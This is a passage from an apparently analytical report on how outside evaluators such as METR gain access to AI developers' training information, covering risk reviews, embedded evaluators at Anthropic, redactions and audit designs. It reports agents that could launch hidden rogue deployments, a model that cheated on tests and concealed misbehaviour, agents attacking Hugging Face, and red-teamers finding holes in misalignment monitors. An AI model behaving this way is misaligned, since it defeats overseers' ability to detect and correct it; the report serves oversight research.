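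In May, METR reviewed a separate Anthropic argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had initially given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR called the reported result inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

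This case had little to do with training methods, but it shows why an evaluator should see the evidence behind a summary. METR found the mistake because Anthropic gave it the questions and more details about the replies. But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't fully judge whether those conversations had put pressure on employees. The lowest option on the survey was a chance below 50%, which is far too broad to establish a very low risk. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of its own tests and the model's record in public use.

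### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, sets out the process:

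1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and its pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits after their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

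METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find or shut them down. It expected the agents to become more capable of this in the following months.

Part of that conclusion depended on facts about architecture and training. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it crucial that the architecture of the companies' most capable models did not let any of them reason through a long series of steps, each depending on the last, without writing them out. METR also relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

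These facts supported METR's finding that monitoring AI reasoning was likely to work on hard tasks. METR also had evidence from testing models on four benchmarks with their reasoning switched off and from studying experiments on how misleading a chain of thought can be. Outsiders could partly test the architectural claim this way, because a model that could reason at length without writing anything should have done well on difficult problems even with its reasoning switched off.

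The statement about training was harder to test and narrower than it may seem. Anthropic and OpenAI had both accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders, but each could still truthfully say that it had not intentionally trained its models' reasoning to look legible. The exposure probably did little to weaken METR's finding, which concerned hard tasks rather than short, simple thoughts.

The architectural finding applies only to the models that METR assessed. METR would need new information to reach the same conclusion about later models such as GPT-6 Astra. It tentatively planned another round of reviews for late 2026.

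### The companies' control over publication

No company had a veto over the Frontier Risk Report, and METR described this as an improvement over earlier arrangements. The table compares the agreements for the reviews that relied on information about training or architecture.

| Assessment | Non-public information about training or architecture | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
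| GPT-5, August 2025 | Checklist answers | OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR redacted some details |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist answers and one interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and made no changes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Five redacted passages and answers to METR's questions | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and METR reworded one point |
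| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Facts about architecture and statements about training | Companies approved the release of non-public facts but not the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Updated answers to the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |

Companies still had considerable influence over the Frontier Risk Report. Any of them could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked the findings.

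Participants could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't note these redactions. Some basic information is also not public. For instance, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that METR didn't say whether it had tested Claude Mythos Preview.

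METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Omitting poorly supported claims is normal scientific caution, but METR did so partly to protect its access, and readers can't see whether it held favourable claims to the same standard.

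METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the next month was again subject to company approval. METR (2026) explained that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning is warranted because an informal understanding is most likely to fail when a conclusion would seriously damage the company, and the public might never learn about the dispute.

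### Protecting what companies disclose

A company that shares training information has to trust METR's security as well as its discretion. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Staff give every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its responses, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code that other staff can't open.

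The policy also covers less obvious leaks. A calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market can reveal a project. Saying that METR does not have access to one model can help people guess which one it does have access to. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of mistakes and near misses.

METR's technical controls include physical security keys or similar login methods, approved devices, software restrictions, and encryption that lets only authorised computers read certain documents. It has outside experts review its security and conducts tests and audits at least once a year. These measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, which assesses the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, not how well they work over time.

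Technical controls can't stop an evaluator from carrying know-how from one developer to another. METR also holds secrets from competing developers, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers had probed its systems earlier in 2026.

Confidentiality also limits the assessments. At first, only a small team at METR could discuss Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, so fewer colleagues could look for errors in the analysis. Staff are also not allowed to use non-public information when commenting publicly on a developer, so the people who know most about a company's training may be unable to correct a misleading public claim about it.

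### What a written answer can establish

A specific written answer is fairly good evidence of a company's policy and of what the people who wrote it believed. It also gives employees a definite claim to contradict, which is why METR asked Anthropic to make its checklist answers available to staff. Asking the question can also prompt an investigation, as it did for Opus 4.

Written answers are much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong by accident. Many of the checklist's assumptions are about what the company knows, such as whether it knows of any reason to distrust the chain of thought. A company that has never searched its training records can honestly say that it knows of no problem. OpenAI gave its assurance about GPT-5 nine months before it disclosed grading errors in the training of later models. The disclosure doesn't show that the assurance was wrong, but METR couldn't have told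 from reading the assurance whether it was correct or an honest mistake.

How much an answer adds depends on what else the evaluator can test.

| The company's claim | What an evaluator can test without the records | Records that would provide stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reason at length without writing | Performance with reasoning switched off | Architecture and code |
| Effective compute grew by a stated amount | Whether the model's abilities fit the trend | Training logs and the company's calculation |
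| Graders didn't penalise misaligned reasoning | Chains of thought, though their contents may be misleading | Grader configurations and inputs |
| RL doesn't reward power-seeking | The finished model's behaviour | Training environments and scoring rules |

METR acknowledged this limit in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. It gave OpenAI some credit for not training against the chain of thought. But METR might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

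Even a small sample of records would add a lot to a written answer about what graders received. If graders received the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, as in Anthropic's larger error, a random sample of 100 grader inputs would have more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). At OpenAI's rate of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance would be about 78%. For Anthropic's smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, it would be at most 1%, so an evaluator would need an automated search. The evaluator would also have to choose the sample or verify that it was random, because otherwise a company could leave out the part of training where the mistake occurred.

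## METR's team inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company, where they could look for information themselves rather than depend heavily on what the company chose to send, as METR had in its earlier reviews of AI companies. Three weeks later, METR published a separate study of how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic had removed from it most of the evidence METR found most informative.

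### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He wanted external evaluators inside the leading developers and named METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's.

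Amodei wrote that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported that OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence" days later. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

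At the end of the month, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding", and it contains no rules for conducting the evaluations. Each company and its evaluators still had to agree on what the evaluators could see and publish.

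### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

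Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

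The replies are consistent with much of what the unnamed sources described. Anthropic openly kept a veto over new evaluators. OpenAI's right to redact could also have a large effect, because the facts that reveal a model's risk are often the ones a company considers valuable. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

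A developer can influence a report without having a veto, as an earlier investigation at OpenAI showed. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the evidence, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

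OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

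METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July. It set out the questions an investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. Transcripts can show what an agent did during an incident, but to learn why, investigators may also need to know what the agent's training rewarded. A developer is more likely to consider that information a trade secret than the transcripts.

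### Preventing leaks between developers

According to Reuters, negotiators discussed two safeguards against leaks. The developer's employees could watch embedded evaluators as they worked, and evaluators could be barred from working at more than one company at a time.

Observers might deter theft, but they would also make employees less willing to speak frankly. A researcher who suspects that a grader has been reading chains of thought may not want to mention it in front of a manager's representative. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be hard to reconcile with constant observation.

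Barring evaluators from working with more than one developer at a time would make them less likely to carry a technique from one to another, though an evaluator who later moved to a different developer would still remember what they had learned. A bar on individuals would let METR assign different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, but a bar on whole organisations would prevent reviews like its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies at once.

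The evaluator's own computers are another weak point. In May 2026, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR increased its spending on security. Anthropic later issued company laptops, which let evaluators examine sensitive records without copying them to another organisation's systems.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

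METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can describe a redaction and publicly dispute it, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

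| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object | None yet |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Waiting gives the company time to find out whether an evaluator is competent and discreet, but it also means a new evaluator has to satisfy Anthropic before publishing freely.

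### Training information and model architecture

Anthropic employees can share almost anything with METR's team except customer data, legally privileged information and information about model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Training methods and computing power are not among the exceptions, so the team can learn a great deal about training.

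The rules for publishing such information are less clear. The redaction categories Anthropic announced include customer data, privileged information and architecture, with no mention of training methods or computing power. But news reports give these categories as examples, so the full list may be longer. Anthropic is unlikely to have given METR the right to publish an undisclosed training technique in full.

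Reports also differ on whether the team can see the models' architecture. Reuters describes it as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the same story, says only that Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details" from publications. If CNA's account is right, METR could examine the architecture and publish a conclusion about it.

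METR's Frontier Risk Report depended on knowing that the companies' best models could not reason at length without writing the steps down. If the embedded team is given no information about architecture, it would know less about this than the METR staff who reviewed Anthropic in March. Anthropic may make exceptions, given its earlier statement about sharing architectural information highly relevant to risk. For some purposes, a single confirmed statement about whether a model can reason at length without writing the steps down would be enough, and it would reveal little about the design.

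METR published its own conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement. Besides private interviews, it asked for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly satisfy the condition on redactions. Dropping the veto should make timely publication easier, although a dispute over redactions could still delay it.

### The study of research acceleration

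On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study began in August, before Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic describes the study as separate from the embedded evaluator programme, and the two had different terms.

| | Embedded team | Acceleration study |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Six | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time |
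| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Data that Anthropic supplied and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could redact | Narrowly defined categories | Any non-public information |
| METR's response to redactions | Describe them and dispute them publicly | Disclose them and say whether findings depended on them |

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. The answers affect how long developers and governments have to prepare for more dangerous models. Finding them requires detailed knowledge of training, because a model can improve through more computing power, better data or better methods.

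The staff estimate in the table comes from an unsigned Bot Mutiny article, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

Anthropic gave METR much more training information than earlier reviewers had reported receiving. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data, which included:

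- the efficiency of algorithms and the strength of models over time, in both pretraining and RL;
- the computing power used for training, and improvements in how efficiently Anthropic used its computers and data;
- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- staff numbers, the code that staff produced and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

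Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld some other information. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably improved the study, but it also made METR more dependent on the company's choice of evidence.

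### How METR measured the acceleration

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It divided the index's rate of growth since October 2025 by the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

acceleration = recent growth per year / earlier growth per year

The result was 1.9, so one recent year brought about as much progress as 1.9 earlier years. Other calculations gave different answers.

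| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. The public could not have made this estimate from released models.

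The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have been slower. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, even an ordinary rate afterwards would look like an acceleration.

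### Computing power and the contribution of AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could have kept growing at a steady rate, but that would have added about as much progress each year as before.

Suppose a model's score used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from additional computing power and 5 from better methods and data, and now rises by 19. If computing power still contributes 5 points, methods and data must contribute 14, or 2.8 times as much as before. Research progress would then have accelerated more than the overall score, which rises 1.9 times as fast. METR's full analysis separated the contributions of computing power, data and algorithms, but readers of the public version can't reconstruct that calculation.

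METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is a share of the additional speed, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the earlier rate of 1. Without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.18 times the earlier rate. If the overall rate was instead 1.4 times the earlier one, which is the lower estimate, AI would have added only 0.32.

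The evidence for this share included interviews and staff surveys. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and a company doesn't necessarily get faster when its individual employees do.

If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of its original time. It finishes about 1.8 times as fast, even though some of the people working on it are 12 times as productive.

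Employees told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. They saw signs that this might soon change. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

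The study surprised some specialists. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. But an attentive outsider could have guessed part of the result, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### What Anthropic redacted

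METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

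Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

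This argument is plausible for records of which methods worked, since competitors could adopt those methods as other teams adopted DeepSeek's. It is less persuasive for broad results, such as the share of progress that came from better algorithms, although even a percentage might influence how a rival spends its money. Readers can't tell how much of the missing material is records of methods and how much is broad results.

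They also cannot tell whether Anthropic made a redaction to prevent proliferation or to protect its lead, because a redaction that does the first also does the second. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The study's terms gave METR no right to reject a redaction that it considered commercial.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. But publication would have let other specialists test those interpretations.

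Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made a more general case for publishing evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are not yet standardised enough for an auditor simply to confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, outside researchers can't help develop the standards auditors will need.

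Her argument is strongest for the acceleration study, in which a small team had to make several difficult judgements. It is weaker for a simple fact with an agreed test, such as whether a grader's input contained a chain of thought. A competent evaluator can publish that kind of answer and explain how it checked, without most of the underlying records.

Anthropic could also show the full report to people other than METR without publishing it. thezvi suggests Congress should ask to see the report and use a subpoena to obtain what Anthropic knows. Officials and their advisers could then question METR's interpretation without giving competitors the evidence, as long as they kept it secure.

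### A difference between two versions of a risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of 2.

Anthropic was less definite in private, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought that describing the speed-up as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

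The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not make clear enough how close the company was to the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

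Anthropic could have avoided much of this problem by publishing the estimate with its uncertainty. That would not have revealed the methods behind the acceleration, and the company was already publishing similar estimates with new models.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures regulators have developed over decades. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave some areas unexamined.

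The acceleration study gives a rough idea of the team's capacity. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten studies of that size if they do nothing else. That many studies would be useful, but Anthropic trains models continuously and keeps changing its methods.

Some questions about training need much less time. An embedded evaluator could spend a few hours reading a sample of grader inputs, as Redwood Research suggested after Anthropic's larger grading error, or check that the company's automated searches covered every training run. Six people could therefore check specific claims about training fairly well, but they couldn't certify that nothing else had gone wrong. Krell wants Anthropic to expand the team as its models become more capable.

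### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. An evaluator may soften a criticism without being asked, as METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face investigation suggests.

METR's financial independence and its right to dispute redactions reduce this problem. In November, METR also published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's risk report had understated the acceleration. But the main result supported Amodei's argument that progress had become dangerously fast, so the episode is a limited test of whether METR would publish something that seriously damaged the company. A stronger safeguard would be for a regulator or another independent body to choose the evaluator and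 guarantee its access.

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The two companies are working on an arrangement covering model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks that models behave as intended. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging finding by Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales.

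Punto Informatico reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, which includes not owning its shares or receiving funding from it. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is a different financial tie, but it could create a similar incentive. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Faculty could support that principle by publishing how much business Accenture does with Anthropic and explaining who can overrule Faculty's evaluators. OpenAI has separately proposed that developers and evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest.

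### Testing OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI promised a similar embedded arrangement, but METR's next published work there was narrower. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents, and had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

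These exercises are further evidence that a very small team can find real problems when it has a specific target. They also need less sensitive information than the acceleration study, because testers can try to evade a monitor without knowing the developer's training recipe. Monitors that read chains of thought are a partial exception, because their value also depends on how the developer trained its models.

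## Checking a training run without revealing the method

METR's team inside Anthropic can open training records for itself, but the arrangement still requires a lot of trust. Anthropic has to trust six people not to take its methods elsewhere, and the public has to trust what they report. Other proposals would reduce the need for trust through office procedures, special hardware and cryptography.

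*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes a plan that draws on all three. Independent auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead if the company runs a riskier model internally. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

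### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Information about training | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Written statements about the training process | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs | Already |
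| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the data, records of computing power, staff interviews | Faults in records outside the sample; sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All training data, detailed logs, and cryptographic evidence of where the logs came from | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
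| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that developers and funders invest heavily soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

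The main advantage of AAL-3 over AAL-2 is a much better chance of catching a company that lies. An AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. That would still uncover many honest mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI described their grading errors as accidents, so an AAL-2 auditor who sampled the graders' inputs could have found the larger ones. An AAL-1 auditor would have received only a written statement, like the one OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5.

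### Missing records and later changes

At the higher levels, an auditor must be confident that the company has left out nothing important. This is hard because small actions can have large consequences. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of an employee disabling a safety feature or carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

One partial solution is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares a company's computing power with the work it has declared. Suppose a company's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared work accounts for 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 chip-hours are only about 4% of the total, but they are enough to run 512 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train R1, for 24 days. Compute accounting therefore limits the size of a hidden training run but doesn't rule one out. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewarding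 whistleblowers and having auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Embedded auditors can watch for such changes in person. A more technical option is a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. It could carry continuous reports that a data centre was still running an audited model and not training a new one, without giving outsiders a way to send commands back in.

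The remaining obstacle is that the records an auditor needs often contain the secrets a developer wants to protect. Brundage and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control research.

### The trade-off in arms control

Arms races are expensive, so rival states could often both gain by agreeing to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements usually fail because of monitoring. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage.

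They model an agreement between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that might detect it. Without inspections, the agreement can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where:

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period;
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the total value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war;
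- G is how much better off the cheating state is if it succeeds than if its rival catches and punishes it;
- k is the cost of the attempt;
- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one.

The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose k is negligible, λ is 10% and G is twice S. Leaving out δ, which appears on both sides, the expected gain is 0.2S. If τ is 5%, the expected loss is 0.145S and the state will cheat. If τ is 20%, the expected loss is 0.28S and the agreement can hold.

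Inspections increase transparency, but they may also reveal weak points that would help the rival in a war. The rival might then do better by breaking the agreement and attacking. Coe and Vaynman show that under some conditions no amount of inspection provides enough transparency without also making an attack worthwhile.

States have resisted arms inspections when they feared that rivals would exploit what inspectors learned. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which other states could count through ordinary espionage.

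Training records create a similar conflict, because a log of what a grader received also shows which tasks the developer used and perhaps how it scored them. The conflict is less severe when the auditor is a private organisation that can sign a contract and has no model of its own to improve. It would be much more severe under an agreement between the United States and China, for which Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may be necessary.

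Going by the warship agreement, checks could start with claims that outsiders can test without any records. METR did this when it tested models with their reasoning switched off.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that better monitoring technology can also improve spying, so it won't necessarily make agreements easier. A search tool that lets an auditor quickly find faults in training logs could also let a dishonest auditor quickly find the best techniques.

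### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees an evaluator's test questions, it could train its next model on them and make the results meaningless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the problem using sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

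P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

Training details can be both information that the model owner wants to keep private (P_M) and information that the evaluator requires (R_E), since they help competitors save computing power and help evaluators explain a model's behaviour. But some of what evaluators need is fairly general, such as whether the developer did any safety fine-tuning, so the overlap is smaller than the full training recipe. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private.

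### Vetted people and secure rooms

The simplest protections control who sees the records and where. A developer can require background checks for auditors, lend them monitored laptops, or make them read documents in its offices. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements. They put sensitive files in a "clean room" and let only a "clean team" read them. The team's members take no part in decisions that the information could improperly influence.

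*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests clean rooms, tiered permissions and time limits even for a developer's own auditors. It notes that technical access makes an audit more informative but increases the security risk.

A developer can also split the information among several auditors. To check that no grader received chains of thought, one auditor could read the graders' inputs while another compared the list of training runs with the computing records. Neither would learn the whole method. But they could miss a fault that involves both sets of records, just as an auditor who examines one model can miss a risk elsewhere in the company.

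Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise records and remove sensitive details. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which can be a serious weakness. METR found the misreported survey answer in Anthropic's risk report because it received more than a summary of the results.

Developers could use most of these methods now, although vetting takes time.

### Secure enclaves

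A secure enclave lets an auditor run a program on data that the auditor can't read or copy. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so the rest of the machine can't read them. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program inside.

An enclave could check a claim about graders in the following way:

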